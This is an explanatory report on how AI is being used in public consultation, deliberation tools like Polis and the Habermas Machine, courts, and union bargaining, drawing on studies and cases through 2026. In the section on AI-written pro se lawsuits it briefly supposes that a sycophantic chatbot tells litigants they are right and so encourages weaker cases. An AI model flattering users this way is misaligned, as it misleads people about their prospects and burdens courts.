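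Agencies could require commenters to prove who they are. This would have blocked most of the fabricated net neutrality comments, but it wouldn't stop real people from sending text that a lobby group's AI had written for them. It might also silence people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as employees who know that their company's safety records are false. In rulemaking, a good argument should count no matter who makes it. Proof of identity is more useful when officials count the comments on each side, for instance to report that 70% oppose a rule.

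Officials who want to know what the public thinks can choose participants at random, so that a lobby can't flood the meeting. An open consultation is a poor guide to public opinion even without fake responses, because people choose whether to respond. The Department for Transport therefore warns against treating how often a theme appears in responses as the share of the public that holds the view.

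But random selection excludes nearly everyone. Each UK adult has less than one chance in 250,000 of a seat on a national panel of 200, so most people are represented by someone who resembles them. The panel is also unlikely to include the engineer who knows why a particular valve fails. An agency could use a panel to learn which trade-offs people accept and keep the open comment process for collecting facts and objections.

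### How Polis maps agreement

Polis, an online platform that Taiwan used in 2015 when deciding how to regulate Uber, helps people find out what they agree on, mainly by having them vote. Participants write short statements, such as "Drivers should have the same insurance as taxis", and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. They cannot reply to one another, so they have little chance to quarrel.

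The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Polis uses a statistical method called principal component analysis to turn the table into a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike appear close together. It then divides people into groups and looks for statements that every group supports.

Suppose Polis finds two groups, one with 750 people and the other with 250. In the larger group 90% support statement A, as do 20% of the smaller one, while 70% of each group support statement B. A simple count would put A ahead, with 72.5% of all participants against 70%. Polis instead multiplies the two groups' levels of support (with a small correction for groups with few votes, ignored here). A scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so B ranks higher. Participants who want their statements to score well therefore have a reason to write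 ones that appeal to their opponents.

Polis lets thousands of people take part directly, and each vote takes seconds. But *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that such platforms make little use of the reasons people give. Two groups may support the same statement for incompatible reasons, then disagree when someone turns it into a law. A vague statement can also score well because nobody objects to it.

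### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a tool that works with people's reasons as well as their votes. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Groups of about five people used it to discuss questions such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

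1. Each participant privately writes a short paragraph with an opinion and usually the reasons for it.
2. A language model combines the opinions into a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model, trained on how earlier participants ranked such statements, predicts how each member of the group would rank them.
4. The system runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings to decide which statements to show the group.
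5. Participants rank those statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements. Participants rank these too, and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The election can select a compromise that few people rank first. Suppose the candidate proposals are to lower the voting age, keep it as it is, or lower it only for local elections. The model predicts that, of five people, two would rank lowering it first, two would rank keeping it first, and all four would rank the local option second. The fifth would rank the local option first. The local option then beats each of the others by three votes to two.

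The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, a member of each group acted as mediator and wrote statements to compete with the machine's, with a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. The mediators were amateurs with some training, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional.

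Discussion through the machine also increased agreement. Researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, which is zero when the group is evenly split and 100 points when it is unanimous. The gap grew by about eight points on average, but did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The increase did not come from ignoring minorities, who made up 29% of a divided group on average and whose opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one.

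An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when groups preferred the human mediator's statement. The benefit may therefore come from having a mediator who consults everyone privately, and AI makes such mediators cheap.

The researchers repeated the experiment in three one-hour online sessions with 200 people selected to match the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears, and the machine does not check facts. The experiment therefore shows that opinions moved in the same direction, but not that they became better informed.

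### Objections to AI mediation

Some critics suspect that people accept the machine's statements partly because they think a computer is neutral. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may trust it because they misunderstand how its designers tuned the models and chose the ranking method. These choices are partly political. An earlier version could weigh everyone's preferences equally or consider only the person who disagreed most, and the two rules can produce different statements from the same opinions. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, adds that people who trust the machine may examine its statements less critically.

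Another objection is that deliberation should not aim at agreement. Volpe, whose argument appears in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), points out that Habermas did not think it should. A group may learn more from a clear account of why it disagrees. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it is fair to both sides. Even so, the system selects statements for predicted approval, and nothing in that process favors keeping an uncomfortable point that most of the group would rather leave out.

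That problem could get worse in larger groups. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking a very large group's approval might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to tell whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions included opinions the model had made up. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more rounds. Participants could inspect the statements at each level. However, a view held by 10% of people would have about one supporter at each table and might disappear in the first round. The researchers say the method still needs testing in real settings.

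*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if it involved AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An assembly that invites a random sample of people could therefore end up with too few people who distrust AI, and adding more participants would not correct this.

The Habermas Machine requires more work from participants than the other tools described so far, because they have to write, criticise and vote. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this work as the limit on the system's growth and proposes sending AI representatives to deliberate instead. A faster mediator does not reduce the time that participants spend reading and writing. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 people would spend a total of 250 hours on a single question.

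### AI delegates

An AI delegate would do that reading and writing for a participant. Kulveit and colleagues hope that delegates could represent people's interests faithfully while keeping up with the competition that is pushing people out. In *How AI Will Change Democracy*, Bruce Schneier writes that voters have complicated views but can express them only by choosing between a few candidates. He suggests that millions of personal AIs could instead debate the details of a policy for them.

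A delegate has to work out what its owner would want in situations the owner never mentioned. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, who also have to apply general language to unforeseen cases. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that this is difficult because people who make rules do not know what facts will arise and have not fully decided what they are trying to achieve. A resident who tells a delegate to "oppose new traffic" may not know whether that includes a bus lane until somebody proposes one. In a public meeting, the resident would have to think about it and might change their mind. If a delegate guesses correctly, the resident is spared that effort but never forms the opinion the delegate expresses.

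Checking an AI delegate's work soon takes as long as voting without one. Schneier imagines that with AI advice, voters could decide five or six hundred ballot measures instead of five or six. At ten minutes each, 500 measures would take about 83 hours. Most people would just accept the advice, and Schneier worries that they might become politically passive. Their influence would then depend on the company that runs the delegate, which may also be able to shape their opinions.

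Delegates could also make deals directly with one another. As Broughel describes it, Séb Krier and others have proposed that personal agents could replace shared formal rules with millions or billions of separate negotiations. The idea builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people can settle many conflicts by bargaining if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining takes no time, effort or money. Bringing hundreds of neighbours together normally takes a lot of time and money, but AI agents might do it in seconds.

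Suppose a bar would earn £600 more a night by staying open late, and the noise would cost its neighbours £400 in lost sleep. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the bar's agent can offer them £500 and both sides gain. If the bar has a right to make noise, the neighbours cannot offer enough to make it close earlier, so they get nothing. The bar stays open late in both cases, but the rule about noise decides whether the neighbours are compensated. Agents cannot settle that rule by bargaining, because each side's bargaining position depends on it.

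Broughel and Caputo disagree about much else, but both reject the proposal, which Broughel calls a fantasy. The example of the bar supports them. Air pollution is an even harder case because it affects millions of people, including children too young to instruct an agent. A poor family may also accept a serious risk in return for a small payment because it needs the money, and a legislature can decide that nobody should have to make that trade.

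Agents could still be useful within rules that a legislature has set, for instance by agreeing on which nights the bar stays open late. A resident could tell their agent to ask before accepting any deal that lasts more than a month. Having the agent ask more often would involve the resident more but also make the bargaining take longer.

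## Courts and tribunals

People who cannot settle a conflict by bargaining can go to court. A judge can order an AI company to stop a harmful practice or compensate the people it hurt, even if no regulator has acted. Courts are an unusual safeguard against gradual disempowerment because one person can start a case without first persuading a majority or an official, but the ruling often comes years after the harm.

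### The ROSS case

The start-up ROSS Intelligence sold an AI search engine for lawyers that competed with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. ROSS trained it on about 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with good and bad answers. The memos' writers had based many of the questions on Westlaw's copyrighted summaries of points of law. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in May 2020. According to the law firm Klehr's *Delaware federal court rejects an AI company's fair use defense*, this was the first lawsuit to accuse an AI developer of infringing copyright by training a model.

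In September 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas declined to decide the main questions without a trial. In 2025 he changed his position and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 of the summaries. The appeals court upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026, more than six years after the lawsuit began. Writing for the court, Judge Montgomery-Reeves held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that ROSS's copying was not "fair use", the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission.

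ROSS had already gone out of business when Bibas ruled against it, so there was little left to stop, and a defunct company may be unable to pay damages. The Third Circuit's decision upholding his ruling was the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. But it concerned software that only returned passages from existing court opinions. ChatGPT came out while the case was pending, two and a half years after Thomson Reuters sued.

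AI could have saved only part of that time. A drafting tool might have shortened the three and a half months the appeals judges took from hearing to ruling. But about a year and a half of the delay passed between Bibas's two rulings, and a faster first opinion would only have brought forward an answer he later abandoned. Thomson Reuters was able to wait, but someone who loses a flat because a landlord's screening software confused them with a stranger needs an answer within weeks.

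### Search and sorting

Courts use AI for tasks that require very different amounts of judgement. Transcription requires almost none, since anyone who doubts a sentence can replay the recording. Search requires more, because it affects which past cases a judge sees. Legal research is the most common use of AI among US federal judges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). More than 60% of the judges who answered a survey had used AI at work at least once, but only 22.4% used it weekly or daily. The survey went to a random sample of 502 judges, and 112 replied, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

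In the Brazilian state of Ceará, a court clerk has to prepare a document, such as a summons to a defendant, to carry out each ruling. A sorting tool called MIDAS groups rulings with similar wording, so a clerk can work out once what ten debt-collection rulings require and produce all ten documents together. A mistaken grouping wastes time but does not change who wins.

*AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) compared 62 clerks with and without MIDAS in the summer of 2025. Time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12, and clerks with the tool produced 37% more documents a day. The researchers randomised rulings but not clerks, and had no data on the quality of the documents.

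Although the clerks worked faster, the documents did not come out sooner. For rulings of normal priority, the median wait was six days in the group with MIDAS and two days in the group without it. The groups handled somewhat different kinds of ruling, which may explain part of the difference. But MIDAS also works in batches, so rulings have to wait until similar ones accumulate, which is why urgent rulings mostly bypassed it.

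Ceará's state courts received 692,630 new cases in 2025 and ended the year with more than a million pending. Brazil as a whole had 83.8 million pending cases and 18,000 judges in 2023, according to *The Justice 4.0 Program* (2025) by CNJ, the national council that oversees the courts. By June 2026 the chief justice, Edson Fachin, was citing 75 million cases, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). The backlog may be shrinking, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of cases.

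The average time from filing to judgment in Ceará's courts fell from over three years to 16 months between 2021 and 2025, according to the IDB's *Digital Tools Improve the Efficiency of Justice Services in Brazil* (2026). The IDB, a development bank, helped pay for the reforms. They also included new equipment and staff training, so AI explains only part of the drop. Pierri and colleagues warn that speeding up clerks' work may just move the backlog to the judges.

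### Draft orders

Some judges already use AI to get through that queue. Roberto Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, moved to a civil court only because he was willing to use AI on what he calls an absurd volume of repetitive work. He says that he and his staff check everything, so this is far from "blind delegation" (Galf, 2026, *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*).

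*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment in Pakistan that tested the effects of giving judges an AI assistant. The researchers built the assistant, JudgeGPT, on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it retrieves the ten best-matching passages from about 129,000 Pakistani court opinions and statutes and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group received the tool and training in how to use it, another received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

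Before the experiment, the average judge decided 115 cases a month and spent 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, or roughly 37 minutes per case. The researchers compared districts where more or fewer judges had received the tool and the training, but did not measure how the time per case changed. A district with the median level of exposure resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3%. If all 118 courts in the experiment gained that much, they would resolve about 218,000 more cases a year, roughly a tenth of the 2.26 million cases pending in Pakistan in 2024.

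The extra speed did not seem to reduce quality. Appeals fell slightly, and a language model that compared judges' opinions from before and after rated the later ones slightly better. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's comparisons about as often as with each other. But the judges had submitted those opinions themselves as coursework, so the opinions may not be typical.

Judges with specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who took the general course. They also used it more for improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that training also reduced the share of inappropriate delegation. Judges can therefore use AI more without handing over more of their judgement.

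### Proposed outcomes in small claims

A tool that proposes the outcome of a case takes over the most judgement from the judge. In a dispute over a £400 rental deposit, it could read the lease, the photographs and the messages, and propose that the landlord return £250. A judge could approve this in minutes. A full hearing can cost more than £400, so without such a tool many tenants would never get a ruling.

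Unusual cases are harder. If the tenant reported a broken boiler one day late because they were in hospital, a human judge might overlook the missed deadline. Katz and Zamir (2026) gave similar conflicts between rules and fairness to three language models and to people, including judges, and collected about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two, but models told to follow the law largely ignored fairness. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A court could also instruct its tool to be lenient, but whoever writes the instruction would set the policy for thousands of cases. In JudgeGPT, judges could neither see nor edit the standing instructions.

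People also tend to see decisions by machines as less fair. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. This removed at least some of the gap in perceived fairness. Litigants may be reassured too easily, though, since they can't see how long the judge considered the recommendation.

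### Lawsuits written with AI

While courts experiment with AI, the people who bring cases are using it too. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts from 2008 to 2025. "Pro se" plaintiffs, who represent themselves, brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. By the last quarter of the data, their share was 22.3%. The average number of these cases per quarter rose by 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number brought through lawyers fell by 3%. The increase was especially large in civil rights cases, but self-representation became less common in immigration and social security cases.

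Cohen-Sasson also analysed the text of 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, because the timing alone does not prove that AI was responsible. The study scored each complaint on three features typical of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It flagged complaints whose combined score passed a threshold based on complaints from before ChatGPT. Some of the older complaints also passed, so the study counted only the increase above that baseline, which came to 13.9% of the complaints that plaintiffs wrote without a standard court form.

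This method can't prove that AI wrote any particular complaint, and it probably misses people who used AI only for research or light editing. But the share of flagged complaints rose closely in line with the number of ChatGPT users, which makes the overall estimate more credible. The flagged complaints looked more professional than the others but had worse outcomes.

| Complaints since ChatGPT, without a court form | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
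|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| From a plaintiff new to the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended at an early stage | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won by the plaintiff, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in win rates could easily be due to chance. The figures for dismissals, early endings and wins cover only cases that have ended, and many recent cases are still pending. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI supplies citations more readily than the specific facts federal judges look for when deciding whether a claim is plausible. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, especially if a sycophantic chatbot tells them they are right.

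These cases add to courts' work, but they also improve access to justice. About 39% of the flagged cases that had ended did so without being dismissed, for example through a settlement or a judgment. If 55% more people sue without a lawyer and the win rate stays the same, the number who win also rises by 55%. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has value even for people who lose. But the poorest do not seem to benefit most, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

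Cohen-Sasson concludes that litigants can adopt AI faster than courts can, because anyone can open a chatbot, while a court has to deal with procurement, ethics rules and concerns about reliability. The study measured only the litigants' side, but few of the federal judges surveyed use AI every week, which fits this conclusion. Cohen-Sasson opposes banning litigants from using AI and recommends that courts train staff, develop ways to sort incoming cases and test their own tools.

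Becker and Nogueira (2026) report in *IA amplia litigância predatória e desafia Judiciário* that Brazilian courts are already looking for ways to detect abusive lawsuits produced in bulk with the help of AI. Fachin expects AI to help detect them too. A filter that looks for repeated wording could also catch honest plaintiffs who used the same chatbot.

### Whether judges follow AI advice

Most experiments on judges have tested risk scores, which predict, for example, whether a defendant will commit an offence if released before trial. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, judges in one trial followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time. They would have made some of the same decisions without the tool, so the figure does not show how often it changed a decision. In several other studies, people frequently overrode the algorithm.

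Overriding an algorithm's recommendation does not always improve the decision. In one laboratory study, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions than people who did not, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in information it lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct.

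Judges may find an AI-drafted order harder to resist than a risk score, because a "high risk" label leaves them to think of their own reasons, while the draft already contains reasons and citations that look genuine.

### Orders with invented citations

Some judges have signed such drafts without noticing that the citations were false. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two court decisions that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order for the judge, a common practice in American trial courts. The state's Court of Appeals threw the order out in June 2025, suggested that AI might have invented the cases, and fined the lawyer $2,500.

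The following month, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Both explained in letters, which Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, that their staff had used AI. An intern working for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had done research with ChatGPT, and the ruling included made-up quotations. A clerk to Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for a draft that named people who had nothing to do with the case. Both judges' chambers released the rulings before completing their usual checks.

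In the federal cases, lawyers for the parties noticed the mistakes. People without a lawyer, who bring a growing share of cases, would have been less likely to catch them. Misuse of AI was still among the main topics when leaders of the US judiciary met in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

### Why judges give reasons

AI can write the reasons for a ruling in seconds, but this is not clearly a gain, because the losing side needs those reasons to see whether the judge understood its argument and to decide whether to appeal. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a woman with severe developmental disabilities in West Virginia whose public healthcare funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using an algorithm. A court sided with her, partly because the contractor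 had given no reasons specific to her case.

People outside a case also learn what the law is from the court's reasons. In the ROSS opinion, the court explained that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose, and noted that the software was not generative. Lawyers for a chatbot company can therefore argue that their client's case is different, and a judge can assess the argument. If the court had announced only that Thomson Reuters had won, nobody would have known what the ruling meant for other companies.

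Writing the reasons also tests the decision, because judges sometimes find that they cannot justify the ruling they had in mind, and change it. A language model can usually produce a plausible argument for either side, so a judge who asks it to justify a conclusion may never discover that the conclusion was weak. Judges avoid this problem when they write the reasons themselves and then use AI to polish them, as the training in Pakistan encouraged.

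### Rules for AI in the courtroom

Courts have also been slow to regulate AI in their own proceedings. In August 2025 the US judiciary published a draft rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. By November 2026 officials were moving towards shelving their work on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. They faced objections about the burden on litigators, could not easily define AI, and were working through a rulemaking process much slower than the technology's development. Meanwhile, judges have to apply older rules to new questions, such as whether a recording is a deepfake.

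Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and the text was due in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

Brazil issued its first directive on AI in courts in 2020, but its courts then developed so many uncoordinated projects that civil society groups have struggled to monitor them, according to Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025). Only 5.5% of Brazilian judges systematically disclose when they use AI, according to official figures reported in Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026). Litigants therefore usually cannot tell whether AI helped write the order that decided their case.

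## Unions and workers' bargaining

Workers can take an employer to court over its use of AI, but those with a union can also negotiate, and strike if the talks fail. Unions represented about 16.5 million American workers in 2025, or 11.2% of the total, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). AI tools can speed up a union's paperwork, but the union's power comes mainly from the employer's need for its members' labour.

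### What slows a union down

Much of a union's daily work is handling grievances, which are formal complaints that the employer has broken the contract. A steward, who represents fellow workers, interviews the member, finds the clause that applies, looks up how the union settled similar cases and files the grievance before a deadline. If management keeps rejecting it, an arbitrator may have to decide.

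Dillon (2026), in *AI on the Union Side*, describes what takes up time at the Utility Workers Union of America. Notes are kept in emails, and the terms of old settlements are hard to find in PDFs. Contracts with different employers vary widely, so a local branch preparing to bargain may not know that another branch has already solved its problem. The union also has to ask employers for figures that only they have, such as staff turnover.

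A new union's first contract takes the longest to negotiate. Bloomberg Law's *What the ‘First Contract’ Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026) reports an average of 463 days in June 2026, almost the same as the 465 days Bloomberg Law reported in 2022. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Long Does It Take to Bargain a Union Contract* cites a similar Bloomberg figure of 461 days for 553 contracts from 2005 to 2025. If the newest average also covers two decades of contracts, faster bargaining in recent years would hardly change it.

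The average also leaves out unions that never reach a contract. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, cites a study in which 43% of new unions still had no contract after two years. The study linked significant delays to employers' illegal tactics. In June 2026, workers who had won union elections at Amazon and Starbucks were still waiting for a contract, according to the institute's *U.S. House could soon pass legislation making it easier for workers*.

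If a union's own preparation holds up the talks for 60 of the 463 days, and AI makes this work ten times faster, the contract could arrive 54 days sooner. But an employer that benefits from delay could use up those days by postponing a few meetings. The Faster Labor Contracts Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2026 and sent to the Senate, would probably save more time. It would set a timetable for bargaining, then mediation and, if necessary, binding arbitration. Good preparation would also matter more under such a law, because the union would have to persuade an arbitrator and the employer could no longer win by waiting.

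### Tools for the union office

The Utility Workers' largest branch, Local 1-2, has nearly 8,000 members and decades of grievance files. It used AI to turn years of these files into standard records that list the dates, contract articles, supervisor, requested remedy and settlement. Staff can then look for patterns, such as one supervisor who disciplines far more people than others. A language model could also draft a new grievance from such records. The steward would still have to check that the draft makes the right complaint, since a model might cite the overtime clause when the member was actually punished for reporting a safety problem.

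The national union is adding AI to its contract database so that staff can search by concept instead of file name. A branch negotiating over subcontracting could see how others have worded their clauses on it. The American Federation of Teachers refers its branches to a similar public resource, the University of California, Berkeley's inventory of technology clauses from US union contracts (AFT, 2026).

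Other tools answer members' questions. Local 18007 of the Utility Workers is developing a chatbot that would explain holiday pay or the steps of a grievance and refer complicated cases to a steward. The Service Employees International Union is also developing one, according to LRI Online's *How Labor Unions Are Leveraging AI to Level Up Organizing*. Dillon reports no figures for time saved or cases won, and nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of a union's AI tools for grievances or contracts.

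Software can also compare the cost of offers. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and the employer offers raises of either 3% a year for three years or 6% now and 1% in each of the next two years. The second offer pays about $1,400 more over the three years but leaves the worker's final salary about $570 lower, which lowers the starting point for the next contract. A spreadsheet can do this calculation. AI would help more with a real offer, which may involve dozens of pay grades, overtime rules and a new health plan, but the union would still depend on the employer for much of the data.

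Employers have the same tools. *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm for employers, describes software that compares a company's union contracts to find inconsistencies the company can use in negotiations. Other tools benchmark public contracts across an industry, and experimental ones draft clauses that favour management. If both sides only prepare faster, neither gains a stronger bargaining position, but a small union branch that could never afford a researcher may gain more from AI than a company with a legal department.

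### Workers' own data

For unions, there is better evidence for tools that collect data about members' work. In 2023 a Colorado union of ride-hailing drivers backed a state pay transparency bill that failed. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The union had only anecdotes and screenshots, and drivers who asked passengers what they had paid risked losing their accounts.

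*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool they built with this union. Drivers use a web app to share their trip and pay records, and the software calculates the platform's share of each fare. In Colorado, 45 drivers contributed records of 76,625 rides, on which the platform kept 30% on average. The drivers surveyed had guessed that the platform took 55%, but the true figure for them was 33%.

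Colorado passed a transparency law in 2024 that has required companies since February 2025 to show drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The organisers believed the data helped them negotiate the bill, particularly examples of rides on which the platform kept 80% or more. But the researchers could not trace any specific provision to the data, and their evaluation was one interview with two organisers. The law did not set a minimum wage or limit the platform's share.

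British drivers have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested this data from Uber for 258 drivers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses the resulting records of 1.5 million trips to study Uber's 2023 switch from a fixed commission to "dynamic pricing", in which an algorithm sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

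| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare (mean) | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's typical share (median) | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but before drivers' costs. Hourly pay fell by 14% with waiting time included and by only 3% without it, so most of the loss came from longer waits. Uber's average share of fares was stable, as the company had said, but it took a larger share of expensive fares, sometimes over half, and lost money on some other trips. No driver could have discovered this from a single account. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

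The drivers were volunteers and may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers. Binns and colleagues also could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of other changes, such as an increase in the number of drivers.

Both projects used ordinary statistics, and the hard part was getting the data. Uber typically responded with 40 to 45 disorganised files per driver. A language model might now help to sort these files, but it could not fill a gap of about a year that appeared when Uber changed the meaning of one field in its records. A union that uses an employer's records to audit the employer's software depends on the employer to keep those records complete.

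The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) is working with Worker Info Exchange on a legal claim over Uber's pay system, according to ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports that the claim has since become a lawsuit relating to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, and that Uber plans to introduce driverless cars in European cities. Even if the drivers win, they could have less power in a few years because Uber may need fewer of them.

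### When AI keeps working during a strike

A strike puts pressure on an employer by making it expensive to refuse the workers' demands. In a hypothetical example, 500 call-centre workers demand improvements that would cost the company $12 million over the life of the contract. A strike would cost the company $1 million a day in lost business, so giving in is cheaper than a strike of more than 12 days. The union has a $1 million strike fund and pays each striker $100 a day, so it can hold out for 20 days, which gives the company good reason to settle.

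Now suppose that AI can answer enough calls during a strike to cut the company's losses to $300,000 a day. Giving in would then save the company money only if the strike would otherwise last more than 40 days. The union still runs out of money after 20 days, so the company can outlast it however quickly the union's office works.

Partial automation can also give a few workers more bargaining power. If a call centre with 500 workers cannot operate without the 20 technicians who maintain its AI, a strike by those 20 could cost the company as much as a strike by all 500 used to. But the other 480 would depend on the technicians being willing to strike for them, and the company would have a strong reason to automate the technicians' work next.

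### Agreements that limit AI

The best-known limits on AI followed strikes. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for nearly five months. The resulting contract protects their authorship and lets them choose to use AI, but leaves open whether studios may train models on their work, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The studios could not have replaced the writers with the language models of 2023. Current models write much better, so the same strike might be less costly to a studio today.

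In 2023, actors won a requirement that studios get their consent and pay them before using AI to copy them (Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* describes the terms). Audiences often pay to see a particular actor, so an unfamiliar AI-generated performer is a poor substitute. In October 2024, nurses at 17 hospitals won a say in the introduction of AI, according to LRI Online, which advises employers. Hospitals still need nurses at the bedside regardless of what software they buy.

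An existing contract can give workers leverage without a new strike. Politico introduced AI reporting tools without the union's permission, and the tools made mistakes. Its journalists forced management into arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. Axios reports that their union, the NewsGuild, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions.

At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, management must notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools. This requirement makes the employer wait, which narrows the speed gap between it and the union. It also makes a faster union office more useful, because staff could use the notice period to test the tool and compare it with what other employers have bought.

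The wording of a clause determines how much it protects workers. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University rules out layoffs that are a "direct result" of using generative AI. If the university gave teaching assistants' work to a chatbot and cut their posts a year later to balance its budget, the union would have to prove that the cuts resulted directly from using the chatbot.

Union contracts that limit AI protect few of the people who may need them. Axios reports that unions represent 4.4% of American workers in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. In a European survey of service-sector unions, 20% had an agreement that addressed AI and another 42% were in talks about it. A union that can still strike effectively has a reason to seek limits on AI now, but contracts expire, and the employer may have less to fear from a strike when the union renegotiates.

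### Training paid for by AI companies

Teachers have obtained commitments from AI companies to fund training. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, which aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. Microsoft is contributing $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million (including $2 million in technical resources) and Anthropic $500,000, or about $58 per teacher in total.

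In return, the companies get a chance to bring their products into schools, according to *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025). The union's terms limit the companies' influence. Educators design and lead the courses, which cover several companies' tools, and the union owns the material. The National Education Association, the largest US teachers' union, set similar terms for a $325,000 grant from Microsoft. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, said nobody else was offering to help.

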